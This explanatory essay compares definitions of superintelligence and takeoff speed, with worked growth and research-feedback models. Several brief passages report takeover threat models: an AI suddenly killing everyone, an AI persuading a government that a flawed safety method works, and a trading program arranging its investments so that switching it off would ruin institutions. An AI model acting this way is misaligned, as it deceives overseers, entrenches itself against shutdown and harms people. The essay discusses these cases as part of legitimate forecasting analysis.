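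## Superintelligence

Most definitions of AGI compare a machine with an individual person. Definitions of superintelligence require a machine to exceed human ability, but they differ on which humans and by how much. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) notes that writers often use "AGI", "superintelligence" and the older word "ultraintelligence" interchangeably.

### Exceeding whom, and by how much

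The older term, "ultraintelligent machine", comes from the statistician I. J. Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines it as a machine that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man ...". Such a machine has to beat the best chess player at chess and the best novelist at writing novels. Good expected it to design even better machines, since designing machines is also an intellectual activity.

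The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "superintelligence" instead. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) quotes his 2014 definition, which covers any mind whose cognitive performance "greatly exceeds" that of humans in "virtually all domains of interest". It calls a system that does this in only one or a few domains, such as a pocket calculator, a "savant". Bostrom's "humans" could mean typical people, the best specialists or everyone together. He also has a stronger standard, "strong superintelligence", which vastly exceeds humanity's combined intellect. In his picture of machine progress, as summarised in the reading guide *Superintelligence 6*, a system reaches this level only after it has become as capable as all of human civilisation.

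In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) uses "AI+" for AI that is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. He uses "AI++" for superintelligence, which must be at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He does not count greater speed alone as greater intelligence.

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, has a definition that sounds more exact. Todd reports that the group defines artificial superintelligence (ASI) as AI whose lead over the best humans, at virtually all cognitive tasks, is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional.

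*From AGI to ASI*, from Google DeepMind, defines an ASI as a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, while taking perhaps a tenth of the time. The experts may use only the technology of 2010. Without some such limit, humans could match an ASI at any task by building one and giving it the task. This standard is higher than the top level of Morris and colleagues' grid, which only requires a system to outperform every individual.

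Companies use the word more loosely. In July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, promised "personal superintelligence" that would help people pursue their own goals. That describes whom the AI would serve, and an assistant could do this without outperforming any expert. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, talks of a "country of geniuses". Lockwood quotes his forecast of AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things", most likely in 2026 or 2027. That is a lower standard than Good's, because the best specialist in each field could still outperform the AI.

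### Thousands of copies of one expert

Suppose a company runs 5,000 copies of an AI system. Each copy matches leading experts in every field but is no better than the best human at any given task. The copies work at human speed and share what they learn. Together they produce more good materials science research each year than all the people in that field, and they could do the same in other fields of similar size.

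| Definition | Does one copy meet it? | Do all 5,000 meet it, as one system? |
|---|---|---|
| Good's ultraintelligent machine | No | Only at work they can divide among themselves |
| Bostrom's superintelligence | No | Arguably, if "humans" means individuals and most domains allow division of labour |
| Bostrom's strong superintelligence | No | No; they outproduce one field, not humanity |
| Chalmers's AI++ | No | Probably not; a large staff is not a mind far above ours |
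| AI Futures Project's ASI | No | Unclear; it depends on how one measures the gaps |
| *From AGI to ASI* | Only in a looser sense | No; there are too few copies |

In the looser sense, which comes from a remark in *From AGI to ASI*, a system at expert level across a broad set of tasks, but never above it, would arguably also be a form of superintelligence. No human is an expert at everything, so each copy of the system would exceed every person in breadth. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* instead calls this level "full" AGI and reserves "superintelligence" for anything beyond it.

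Suppose Ada says that superintelligence exists and Ben says it doesn't. Ada counts all the copies of an AI as one system and compares their combined output with any individual human's. Ben looks at each copy separately and finds nothing that the best human can't do. They agree on how many copies there are, how good each one is and what they produce together. Their dispute is verbal, because if we call what meets Ada's standard superintelligence₁ and what meets Ben's superintelligence₂, both will say that superintelligence₁ exists and superintelligence₂ doesn't.

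Under Ada's standard, a large company would also be superintelligent, because it can outproduce any individual. Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, avoids this problem by requiring a "collective superintelligence" to vastly outperform every current cognitive system, including firms and academic communities, across many very general domains. He distinguishes it from speed superintelligence, which does what a human mind can do but much faster, and from quality superintelligence, which is at least as fast as a human mind and "vastly qualitatively smarter".

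Ada and Ben might still disagree about whether enough copies could do everything one much better mind could. Bostrom imagines MegaEarth, a planet with our technology and a million times our population. If one person in ten billion is a Newton or an Einstein, 700,000 of them would be alive there at once, and he expects new ideas to appear very quickly. But he suspects that no number of ordinary humans could solve some problems, because nobody could split such problems into parts and check each part separately. *Are corporations superintelligent* makes the same point with the example of ten thousand average physicists trying to invent general relativity.

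A commenter on the reading guide *Superintelligence 5* doubts that science is advancing at a furious pace. Europe had fewer than 200 million people in 1700 and still produced Newton, but the number of scientists like him has not grown with the population. By the commenter's own count, significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. The commenter blames poor organisation, since scientists can't read or even notice most of what their colleagues publish. Other readers replied that earlier scientists had made the easy discoveries. One, who had worked on graphene, a form of carbon one atom thick, said each publishable experiment had to be much harder than the last.

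These explanations lead to different predictions about the 5,000 copies. If poor communication holds science back, copies that can share their memories directly should achieve far more than 5,000 human experts. If the easy discoveries have run out, the copies will face the same hard problems as everyone else.

### How much room there is above the best humans

People could stop using the word "superintelligence" and still disagree about how much better than the best human anything could be. In some domains, no improvement is possible. Yudkowsky, in *Superintelligent*, notes that no machine can beat a competent human at tic-tac-toe played on paper, since perfect play by both sides always ends in a draw. So he requires a superintelligence, in each cognitive domain, either to be better than all humans by a significant margin or to perform as well as possible.

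The best argument that there is a lot of room above human performance on other tasks is that the limits of the human brain have little to do with the limits of the tasks. Bostrom notes that neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a microprocessor runs about two billion cycles, and that people can hold only four or five items in working memory. People with congenital amusia can't recognise simple tunes but are otherwise normal, and all humans may lack other whole talents without knowing it. Chalmers finds it implausible that humans are already about as intelligent as any system could be.

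Mathematics now provides direct evidence that AI can solve some problems that the best human specialists have tried and failed to solve. *From AGI to ASI* lists results from 2026 that include the Navier–Stokes proof and a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture. Roughly, the conjecture is that a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions about most random inputs with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer needs. *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (The Quantum Insider, November 2026) reports that an AI system found the proof of the conjecture on the third day of a run.

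A sceptic can accept all this and say it shows what a large amount of work can achieve. The 10,000 agents that spent 88 hours on Navier–Stokes worked 880,000 hours in total, which would take one person 440 years at 2,000 hours a year. According to Scott Aaronson's *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (November 2026), human experts have worked through that proof and understood it. A mouse will never follow a proof, so the gap between these systems and mathematicians is far smaller than the gap between humans and mice that Chalmers describes. This is a good reason to deny that AI++ exists, but a weaker reason to expect little headroom, since following a proof is much easier than finding one.

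In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (October 2026). Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) adds that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. It therefore solved or made progress on about one in eleven. The others may be beyond the model or may only need more computing time, and OpenAI could find out which by letting it try for longer.

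Mathematics is probably a favourable case for superhuman performance, because a system can check its own work and try again. Someone could expect AI to far surpass humans there but barely surpass them at predicting elections, where much depends on events that nobody can observe in advance. Good's and Yudkowsky's definitions cover both domains, so people who agree about mathematics can still disagree about whether anything will ever meet those definitions.

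### Whether one scale can rank such different minds

If one system beats another at every task, it ranks higher on any sensible scale. If each is better at some tasks, the ranking can depend on the scale. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* illustrates Bostrom's definition with a hypothetical system that beats humans in 17 of 20 domains. Whether that counts as "virtually all" domains depends on what the other three are and on how the domains are divided. Splitting mathematics into fifty domains, for example, would make a good mathematician look much more general.

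The strongest argument for a single scale is that Legg and Hutter have already defined one. *From AGI to ASI* uses their measure to place AGI and ASI on one continuum, though it also says that real systems may be far above humans at some things and below them at others. But someone has to choose how much weight the measure gives each task, and a different choice can reverse the ranking of two uneven systems. A commenter on *Superintelligence 6* asks whether one computer is twice as smart as another because it computes twice as many square roots in the same time, or smarter by a fixed amount because it can predict the weather a few days further ahead.

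The AI Futures Project's definition needs more than an order. If *s* is a scale of performance at some task, an ASI must satisfy

$$s(\text{ASI}) - s(\text{best human}) \geq 2\,[\,s(\text{best human}) - s(\text{median professional})\,]$$

Suppose the median professional scores 10 points at a task and the best human scores 100. An ASI then needs at least 100 + 2 × 90 = 280 points. But if we measure performance by the logarithm of the score, so that every tenfold improvement counts as one step, the median professional is at 1 and the best human is at 2. An ASI then needs at least 2 + 2 × 1 = 4, which is 10,000 points. A system that scores 1,000 points passes on the first scale and fails on the second, though both scales rank everyone in the same order.

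Changing a scale's units or zero point doesn't affect this test, but stretching one part of the scale more than another does. The definition therefore requires a scale on which equal distances mean the same thing everywhere. Chess has one in the Elo rating system, where a 400-point lead always means that the stronger player can expect about ten points for every one the weaker player scores. Most cognitive tasks have no such scale. IQ doesn't provide one, because testers get IQ scores by ranking people and fitting the ranks to a bell curve, which doesn't show how far apart two minds are beyond the top of the human range. Tests with a maximum score are even less suitable, because the score required of an ASI can exceed the maximum. For example, if the median professional gets 70% and the best human gets 95%, an ASI would need 145%.

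Without a suitable scale, "twice" has no definite meaning. It can only indicate a lead over the best humans that somebody judges to be large, which is about as precise as Bostrom's "greatly exceeds". Chalmers's comparison with a mouse has the same weakness. He admits that almost any measure on which his argument for an intelligence explosion works can be rescaled so that the argument fails, and he restricts the argument to measures that fit our intuitive judgements.

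He also shows how to make the argument without the word "intelligence". Let G be an ability that helps a system build systems with more of that ability, such as programming, and let H be an ability we care about, such as some kind of scientific reasoning. If G keeps growing and H grows with it, there will be an explosion in H, and we can conclude this without ranking whole minds. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017) likewise argues that the only "domains of interest" relevant to Bostrom's argument are those involved in improving intelligence.

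The dispute then becomes a factual one about which abilities improve together in machines. Chalmers thinks design ability is more likely to bring an explosion in the capacity to do science than in the capacity to be happy. Astra's uneven results on games and office work suggest that even two kinds of problem-solving can improve at different rates for a while.

### How much power extra intelligence brings

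Two people could agree on how well an AI system performs every cognitive task and still disagree about how much it could change the world. Bostrom's short essay *Superintelligence* (2009) gives the classic argument that it could change the world a great deal. Humans dominate the earth because of their brains, not their muscles or teeth, and every technology began as somebody's idea. If a modest difference between our brains and those of other apes had such large effects, a greater difference might have greater ones.

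Recent work with software supports this for computers. According to *From AGI to ASI*, AI has translated a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks. It has also found nearly a thousand flaws in the core of the Linux operating system that would let an ordinary user take over a machine, and drafted patches for them. Someone who found such flaws first and kept them secret could gain control of many computers by thinking alone.

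Most other goals also require materials, experiments and the cooperation of other people. Kevin Kelly, whose objection *Superintelligence 6* summarises, argues that faster thought would not speed up progress much because slower processes would soon hold it back. *From AGI to ASI* calls ASI "neither omniscient nor omnipotent" and warns that it might not be able to cure ageing or restore the climate. Collective intelligence also complicates the comparison with apes. Bostrom himself says that our technological civilisation would have been impossible without our advantage in collective intelligence, although he adds that even small, isolated bands of hunter-gatherers have abilities that trained chimpanzees lack.

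A system might also gain power without being superintelligent in any of these senses. A commenter on the same reading guide imagines a stock-trading program that arranges its investments so that switching it off would ruin many powerful institutions. The program would need exceptional skill in finance, but perhaps in nothing else. So a person who fears such a program and a person who expects no superintelligence for decades may not disagree.

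The mathematical results are weak evidence about power, since a proof requires no laboratory or permission. Medicine would be a better test. AI systems already propose new uses for existing drugs, but people still have to try the drugs on patients. If much better proposals only slightly shortened the time from idea to treatment, that would support Kelly. Bostrom's view that brainpower is the main constraint would look stronger if those proposals led to far fewer failed trials.

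## Takeoff: what fast and slow measure

In *Takeoff speeds*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2018) argued that AI would probably have a slow takeoff, meaning that world output would double over four years before it first doubled within one year. At 3% growth a year, output takes about 23 years to double, so even this slow takeoff would be faster than any growth in economic history. Others use "slow takeoff" for a change that lasts decades.

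### Four things that "speed" can mean

Bostrom measures takeoff as the clock time between the first roughly human-level system and strong superintelligence, which is far beyond humanity's combined intellect. *Superintelligence 6* lists his three categories: slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, moderate takeoff lasts months or years, and fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days. He thought a takeoff lasting decades would give governments time to react and let engineers test each stronger system before building the next.

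How fast a takeoff is depends heavily on when the measurement starts. Tom Davidson's *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* measures from when AI could readily do 20% of the cognitive tasks in the world economy to when it could do all of them. Assuming that AGI arrives by 2100, he gave this about a 50% chance of taking less than three years. When he counted only the tasks involved in AI research and development, the probability fell to about 30%. Both estimates reflect the same view of AI. Davidson expects AI to automate AI research before the rest of the economy, so by the time it can do 20% of all tasks, the automation of research is already further along and progress is faster.

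Under Christiano's test, takeoff is slow if world output completes a four-year doubling before the first one-year doubling begins, and fast if the one-year doubling comes first. (He adds that an eight-year doubling would similarly come before a two-year one, but people usually use the four-year and one-year doublings.) The two periods can't overlap. If they could, almost any economy that doubled in a year would count as slow, because the four years ending with that doubling would also contain a doubling. If output never doubles within a year, there is what Matthew Barnett, in *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, calls "no takeoff".

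Christiano's test doesn't limit how long a takeoff lasts. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) looks for times when world output doubled in n years before it had ever doubled in 4n years. It finds one between 4000 and 3000 BC, and probably another between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture. Generalised in this way, Christiano's test would count a doubling that took a thousand years as a fast takeoff and the Industrial Revolution as a slow one.

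A third approach compares progress with earlier trends. Katja Grace, who founded AI Impacts, calls an advance a discontinuity when it pushes some measure of progress well above what past progress would predict. She measures its size by how many years the same improvement would have taken at the old rate. If output has been growing at 3% a year and then doubles in one year, that year's growth would have taken about 23 years at the old rate. Barnett defines a "continuous takeoff" as one without such surprises. But whether a takeoff counts as continuous then depends on which past we extrapolate from. Someone who extrapolated from the eighteenth century would have badly underestimated progress in the nineteenth, whereas someone who sees history as a series of accelerations might expect another one.

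"Speed" can also refer to how far one AI project gets ahead of everyone else. Yudkowsky's "foom", or hard takeoff, is a scenario in which a single AI quickly becomes too capable for the rest of the world to control. *AI takeoff*, an entry in the wiki of the online forum LessWrong, defines a hard takeoff as short, abrupt and confined to one place. A person who rejects hard takeoff could be rejecting any one of these conditions.

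### Two paths on which the verdicts reverse

Two imaginary futures show how far apart these measures can come.

- In **Early Boom**, AI that still lacks a few essential human skills spreads through the economy. World output grows by 19% a year for four years, which doubles it (1.19⁴ ≈ 2.01), and it doubles again in the fifth year. At the start of that fifth year a laboratory supplies the missing skills, and its system goes from human level to superintelligence in three days.
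- In **Late Boom**, a laboratory builds human-level AI, but every further improvement is difficult, and superintelligence takes another thirty years. Governments keep AI out of most jobs during that time, so output grows by only 3% a year. They then lift the restrictions, and output doubles within a year.

| Measure | Early Boom | Late Boom |
|---|---|---|
| Clock time from human level to superintelligence (Bostrom) | Fast: three days | Slow: thirty years |
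| Order of doublings (Christiano) | Slow: output doubles in four years, then in one | Fast: output grows less than 13% in the four years before it doubles in one |
| Departure from the previous trend in output (Grace) | The doubling year contains about four years of growth at the previous rate | The doubling year contains about 23 years of growth at the previous rate |
| Lead of one project over the rest (Yudkowsky and Hanson) | The story doesn't say | The story doesn't say |

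Bostrom and Christiano could agree on everything that happened in Early Boom, and one of them could still call it fast and the other slow. Davidson's slides, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, distinguish "capabilities takeoff speed", which is how quickly AI improves around human level, from "impact takeoff speed", which is how quickly its effect on the world grows. Early Boom's takeoff is very fast in capabilities and less abrupt in impact.

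The last row of the table would matter a great deal to anyone living through either future. In Early Boom, one laboratory might become more powerful than any government in three days, or its rivals might reach the same point a day later.

*Redefining Fast Takeoff* suggests measuring takeoff by how much AI safety work people can do between human-level AI and superintelligence. If AI had already made every researcher a hundred times as productive, they could do 300 days' worth of today's work in three days, so even a takeoff that short might leave time to do something useful. This measure is closer to what people worried about safety want to know, but it is hard to use. A commenter on the proposal pointed out that nobody knows how much work would be enough, and that people's output can change dramatically in a crisis, as it did in the Second World War.

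### Agreeing on "slow takeoff"

Suppose Nora and Priya both predict a slow takeoff. Nora uses Bostrom's definition. She expects human-level AI soon, then several decades of gradual improvement, with the economy growing at 3% a year for at least the first few. Priya uses Christiano's test and expects output to grow as it does in Early Boom, starting now. Nora expects world output in five years to be about 16% higher than today, while Priya expects it to be four times as large as today.

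Their agreement is verbal, so they could sign the same public statement that takeoff will be slow and then recommend very different policies. Nora might be content to let legislatures and courts adapt at their usual pace, while Priya might want emergency plans this year. If they replaced "slow takeoff" with slow takeoff₁ and slow takeoff₂, or wrote down their growth forecasts, they would notice the disagreement at once.

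Sam Altman's statement that a slow takeoff would be safer can be misread in a similar way. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, which makes the case for this view, notes that he usually says only "slow". The paper was written outside OpenAI, so its reading of him as meaning "slow and continuous" is a guess. A reader who takes "slow" in Bostrom's sense, as lasting decades, would think Altman was predicting, or hoping for, a much calmer future than he may have meant.

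### Why a gradual takeoff can bring powerful AI sooner

Christiano also argued that a slow takeoff means AI has a larger effect on the world, sooner. In a slow takeoff, weaker AI speeds up the research that leads to superintelligence. Suppose superintelligence requires as much research as today's laboratories would do in twenty years. If weaker AI doesn't help them, they will take twenty years, and AI will change little until near the end. But suppose weaker AI doubles the pace of research after five years and doubles it again after ten. The laboratories do five years' worth of work in the first five years and ten years' worth in the next five. They then need only fifteen months for the rest, so they finish in just over eleven years.

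This comparison assumes that both cases require the same amount of research. People who predict a sudden takeoff often think less research remains, perhaps because a few more insights would be enough, so they can expect superintelligence to arrive both suddenly and soon. Others can expect it to arrive gradually and late because they think every improvement will be difficult.

In a discussion with Christiano, Yudkowsky called Christiano's phrasing "disingenuous" (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021). He said that believers in a slow takeoff usually expect AI's large effects at a later date than he does, and expect them earlier only relative to superintelligence, whose date is itself in dispute. Part of this objection is about the word "sooner", which can mean "at an earlier date" (sooner₁) or "longer before superintelligence" (sooner₂). Both men can agree that a slow takeoff brings large effects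 sooner₂. Whether it also brings them sooner₁ depends on how much research is left, and they disagree substantively about that.

### Whether economic output is a good measure

Christiano chose world output as an indicator of AI's other effects, including its military ones. Yudkowsky doesn't expect it to track those effects. In his main scenario, output keeps growing at about 5% a year until an AI suddenly kills everyone. He was willing to call this a one-year doubling of output if the machines' later consumption of the solar system counts as output. By Christiano's test, it is then a fast takeoff. If only human economic activity counts, output never doubles in a year, so by the same test there is no takeoff.

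Output can also accelerate abruptly even when the technology behind it improves steadily. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* makes this point by dividing the economy into a part driven by AI and the rest. Christiano replied with a simple model in which AI perfectly substitutes for human workers, so total output is human output plus AI output.

- If AI output triples every year, the first one-year doubling begins when AI output equals human output, because the total then goes from 1 + 1 = 2 to 1 + 3 = 4. Four years earlier AI produced only 1/81 as much as humans, so the total was about 1.01. It almost doubled in those four years, and ordinary growth in human output would supply the rest. This is a slow takeoff.
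- If AI output grows tenfold every year, the first one-year doubling begins when AI output is only an eighth of human output, because the total then goes from 1.125 to 2.25. In the four years before that, AI added only about 12.5% to the total. This is a fast takeoff.

AI output follows a smooth exponential curve in both cases, and takeoff counts as fast if the curve is steeper than roughly a threefold increase each year. In the same reply, Christiano put the probability of a fast takeoff by his own test at 40–50%, up from 30% when he wrote the essay. But most of that probability came from futures close to the dividing line. He said some reasonable ways of valuing output would probably make takeoff fast and others slow, depending mainly on how much value is assigned to AI research compared with other mental work. So whether such a future counts as a fast takeoff might depend on an accounting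 convention.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, has a more basic objection. He cares most about the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. This could come before growth accelerates, because the two events may require different abilities. Speeding up the whole economy requires building factories, testing products and getting past regulators, but an AI that wanted power might only have to persuade a government that a flawed safety method works. As a parallel, he points out that European powers already ruled most of the Americas by 1700, but growth in world output didn't really pick up until around 1850.

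This parallel is less clear than it looks, because growth in some of the conquering countries was already unusual. Britain's population grew by about 0.39% a year between 1500 and 1700, nearly three times its average rate over the previous five centuries. Someone watching the leading countries rather than the whole world might have had some warning. Kokotajlo accepts that the output of the most advanced countries is a better measure than world output, but thinks that most of his argument still applies with that measure.

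In one of his imaginary cases, which doesn't depend on history, a government and a technology company build a human-level AI that costs $10,000 for each hour of thought. At that price it can't transform the economy, but it is clever enough to neutralise its opponents. People lose control early and with little warning, but this is a slow takeoff by Christiano's test because economic output later doubles over four years before it first doubles in one year.

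Kokotajlo would instead call a takeoff slower to the extent that, before the point of no return, small AI failures serve as warnings, many people are alarmed, there are several leading projects and various kinds of AI, and the world is already visibly strange.

The obvious reply is that people can observe output. Statisticians publish growth figures every year, whereas two people could live through the same year and disagree about whether the public was alarmed enough. They might not recognise the point of no return until long afterwards. Kokotajlo accepts that his definition is less precise, but he would rather sharpen it than use a precise definition that misses what matters.

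Growth figures also depend on how output is measured. Suppose a basket of goods costs $100, and half of that pays for things that AI then makes ten times cheaper. The basket now costs $55. If AI had made those things ten thousand times cheaper, the basket would still cost just over $50, because the price of the other half hasn't changed. An enormous difference in technology would hardly show up in a measure of output based on that basket. Output therefore seems more useful for settling a bet about economic growth than for warning people that they are about to lose control.

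### The debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) reprints the blog posts in which Robin Hanson, an economist, and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about takeoff in late 2008. Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool, which secretly uses a set of tools to improve one another until it can dominate most industries. He thought the closest real example was Douglas Engelbart, whose team demonstrated the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart understood earlier than almost anyone how computers could help people build better computer tools. But his team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s, and its tools never made the team radically productive, even at improving the tools themselves. Hanson argued that this was because most tools need thousands of small insights from a large community, and he asked why a small team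 of AI minds should do any better.

Yudkowsky found the comparison "flabbergasting". He argued that what matters is how quickly a competitor's output feeds back into its own ability to produce more. He expected this feedback to be far stronger in an AI that redesigns itself than in a team of people with better software.

The verbal part of this dispute is whether takeoff will be "fast" or "slow", because "fast takeoff" can mean two things. Fast takeoff₁ means that one project, starting with a tiny share of the world's resources, outgrows everyone else within weeks. Fast takeoff₂ means that the world economy starts to double every few months. Yudkowsky predicted fast takeoff₁. Hanson thought it very unlikely, and in a later book, which Muehlhauser quotes, he likened it to "a super-villain comic book plot". But Hanson expects fast takeoff₂. According to *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, he thinks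 the world economy will probably go through a transition lasting about a decade in the next few centuries, after which it may double every few months or faster. Barnett rightly says that it is inaccurate to describe Hanson as expecting slow growth in AI.

Hanson and Yudkowsky's dispute about fast takeoff₁ is substantive, because they can state it without the words "takeoff", "fast" or "foom" and still expect different outcomes. Hanson expects many firms to share the gains because they copy and trade with one another, while Yudkowsky expects one system to leave everyone else behind.

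They also had a smaller quarrel that was wholly verbal. Hanson published a list of factors that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead of the others, such as how easily information leaks and whether success depends on a few crucial design choices. He titled it "Friendliness Factors" and described an innovation as "unfriendly" if it let one competitor dominate. Yudkowsky, who used "unfriendly" for an AI with harmful goals, objected that a dominant AI could be friendly. He thought "Local vs. Global Takeoff" would have been a clearer title. Hanson apologised and reworded the sentence, and Yudkowsky then agreed with every factor on the list.

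Hanson and Yudkowsky's argument about "singularity" was only partly verbal. Hanson used the word for the arrival of human brains, farming and industry as well as for the arrival of advanced AI. Yudkowsky complained that to use one word for all of these was "very nearly to finish your thesis right there". Without the word, they still disagree about whether the earlier transitions are a good guide to what AI will do. They disagreed about which past events resemble AI in the ways that matter for prediction, rather than about the history itself. When Yudkowsky told the story of how the first self-copying molecule led to all later life, Hanson replied that he disagreed with nothing important in it. Hanson compared the question of which events resemble AI to asking what is similar to a hammer. A mask with the same texture and colours is similar if you want to decorate a wall, but not if you want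 to know how heavy your toolbox will be.

### Proposals to replace "slow" and "fast"

"Slow takeoff" also sounds as if AGI is a long way off. To avoid this confusion, some people have proposed "gradual" and "sudden" instead of "slow" and "fast", and others prefer "smooth" and "sharp". Either pair would make it easier to say that a takeoff could be gradual and still begin next year.

One objection is that "gradual" and "smooth" are still too reassuring, because they suggest that ordinary people will have time to understand what is happening and respond. Scott Alexander, in *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, points out that the face of Mount Everest is gradual and continuous, because each point is only slightly higher or lower than the points a millimetre away, but you still wouldn't want to ski down it. Some of Barnett's readers had a similar complaint about "continuous", since a mathematically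 continuous curve can still be almost vertical.

Others object that "smooth" describes the shape of a curve, when the important thing is how long people have to respond. Even if progress is smooth, only a year could pass between the first AI that transforms research and one that surpasses every human scientist.

The new words also leave open what is gradual or sudden. Early Boom is fairly gradual in its effect on output but sudden in the growth of AI's abilities, so two people could argue about whether it was "gradual" just as they could about whether it was "slow". Any pair of opposites also has to put very different forecasts under one label. One person may call any takeoff longer than six months slow, while another may use the word only for one that lasts more than ten years.

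It may be better to replace the labels with a starting point, an end point and a length of time. For example, Alexander summarizes Davidson as forecasting about three years between AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them, with significantly superhuman AI within another year. Someone could dispute any of those figures without first deciding whether three years is slow.

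## What remains in dispute about takeoff once the word is removed

Suppose everyone who argues about takeoff stopped using the word, along with "fast", "slow" and "foom". They could still disagree about four questions.

- If AI systems did AI research, would each improvement arrive sooner than the last?
- How much could they improve AI without more computer chips?
- Do large gains come in many small steps or in a few jumps?
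- Once AI can do a job, how long does it take before people let it?

The answers are largely independent. Someone could expect research to speed up enormously inside one company while most offices hardly change for a decade.

### When research speeds itself up

A simple model makes the first question precise. Let *A* be the level of AI software, measured by how much useful work it gets out of a fixed number of chips. Let *R* be all the research that has ever gone into improving it, and suppose that

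$$A = R^{\,r}$$

Every time *R* doubles, *A* doubles *r* times. Now suppose AI does all the research, so that the pace of research is proportional to *A*. To double *A*, the researchers must multiply *R* by $2^{1/r}$, so each doubling of *A* takes $2^{1/r}$ times as much research as the one before. But the same chips now do research twice as fast. Each doubling therefore takes

$$\frac{2^{1/r}}{2} = 2^{(1-r)/r}$$

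times as long as the last.

| *r* | Research needed, compared with the last doubling | Time needed, compared with the last doubling | Length of the tenth doubling if the first takes six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.69 times | 1.35 times | About seven years |
| 1 | 2 times | The same | Six months |
| 1.2 | 1.78 times | 0.89 times | About two months |
| 1.5 | 1.59 times | 0.79 times | About three weeks |

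Improvements get harder to find in every row. The outcome depends on whether the AI workforce grows faster than the difficulty does, which happens only if *r* is above 1. AI can help to build better AI, and ideas get harder to find, at both *r* = 0.7 and *r* = 1.5, so neither fact is enough to show whether *r* is above 1.

If *r* stayed at 1.5 forever, infinitely many doublings would fit into about 29 months. That is impossible, so *r* must eventually fall as software approaches the limit of what a chip can do. Two people could agree that *r* is above 1 today and still disagree about whether it will stay there for three doublings or thirty.

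### Estimates of *r*

In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated *r* from the histories of several kinds of software. They got about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish, which implies that progress would slow down, and about 1.4 for computer vision, which implies that it would speed up.

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, has published two papers on the subject. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion*, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson concluded that feedback could overcome diminishing returns. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Houlden gave *r* a range of 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2. At 0.4, each doubling would take nearly three times as long as the last, and at 3.6 it would take about 60% as long. Davidson and Houlden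 put the chance that fully automated AI research would compress more than three years of progress into one year at about 60%, and more than ten years at about 20%.

Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that both papers draw heavily on Besiroglu and colleagues' estimates, so the papers don't independently confirm Epoch AI's work. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* argues that such claims rest on weak data and misspecified models, though it finds suggestive evidence for *r* above 1. Part of the problem is that nobody has a direct record of *R*, so economists use substitutes such as the number of people working in a field. A modest error in the estimated growth rate of *R* can move the estimate of *r* from one side of 1 to the other.

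The same post recommends experiments to measure the returns to research. One reader preferred to study the tasks that AI would have to take over and the obstacles to that, such as the large amount of data that models need or their inability to keep learning on the job. This seems a sensible complement to the experiments, because the formula applies only once AI can do all the research. If people still have to do one essential step, their pace limits the pace of the research.

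### Whether computing power sets the limit

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas. Software can be copied in seconds, but a chip factory takes years to build. If AI multiplied the number of researchers a hundredfold and they all had to share today's chips, most of them might spend their time waiting.

One way to include this in the model is to suppose that the pace of research depends on labour, *L*, and on computing power for experiments, *K*:

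$$\text{pace} \propto L^{\alpha} K^{1-\alpha}$$

If *K* is fixed and *L* grows in proportion to *A*, each doubling of *A* takes $2^{1/r-\alpha}$ times as long as the last. Progress then accelerates only if *r* × α is greater than 1. If labour and computing power matter equally, α is 0.5 and *r* has to be above 2. With *r* at 1.5, each doubling would take 12% longer than the last instead of 21% less.

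"*r*" can itself cause a verbal dispute. It can mean how many times software doubles when the number of researchers and their computing power both double (*r*₁), or when only the number of researchers doubles (*r*₂). If one economist says that *r* is 1.5, meaning *r*₁, and another says that it is 0.75, meaning *r*₂, they could still agree completely.

According to a stronger version of the objection, extra labour cannot make up for missing chips at all. If a project takes 50 days of thinking and 50 days of waiting for experiments, researchers who think ten times faster finish it in 55 days instead of 100, and even infinitely fast ones need 50. On this view, AI can at most double the pace of research.

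Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms have also made experiments and training runs more efficient. If every doubling of *A* also halved the number of chips an experiment needs, fixed computing power would impose no extra limit and the original condition, *r* > 1, would apply again. Whether this reply works depends on how large the experiments must be. If researchers can tell whether an idea is good by testing it on a small model, efficiency gains will keep reducing the computing power each test needs. If they can learn what they need only from experiments near the size of the largest models, more efficient algorithms may lead to larger models, and each test will need as much computing power as before.

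Data from AI companies have not settled whether labour can replace computing power. In 2025 Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, using figures from four companies, found that it could do so easily if they counted experiments of every size, but hardly at all if they counted only experiments near the frontier.

### Jumps or small steps

Yudkowsky and Christiano's 2021 discussion shows that people can agree on a definition and still disagree about what will happen. Both understood Christiano's test, which is based on the order of doublings in world output, but they expected different futures.

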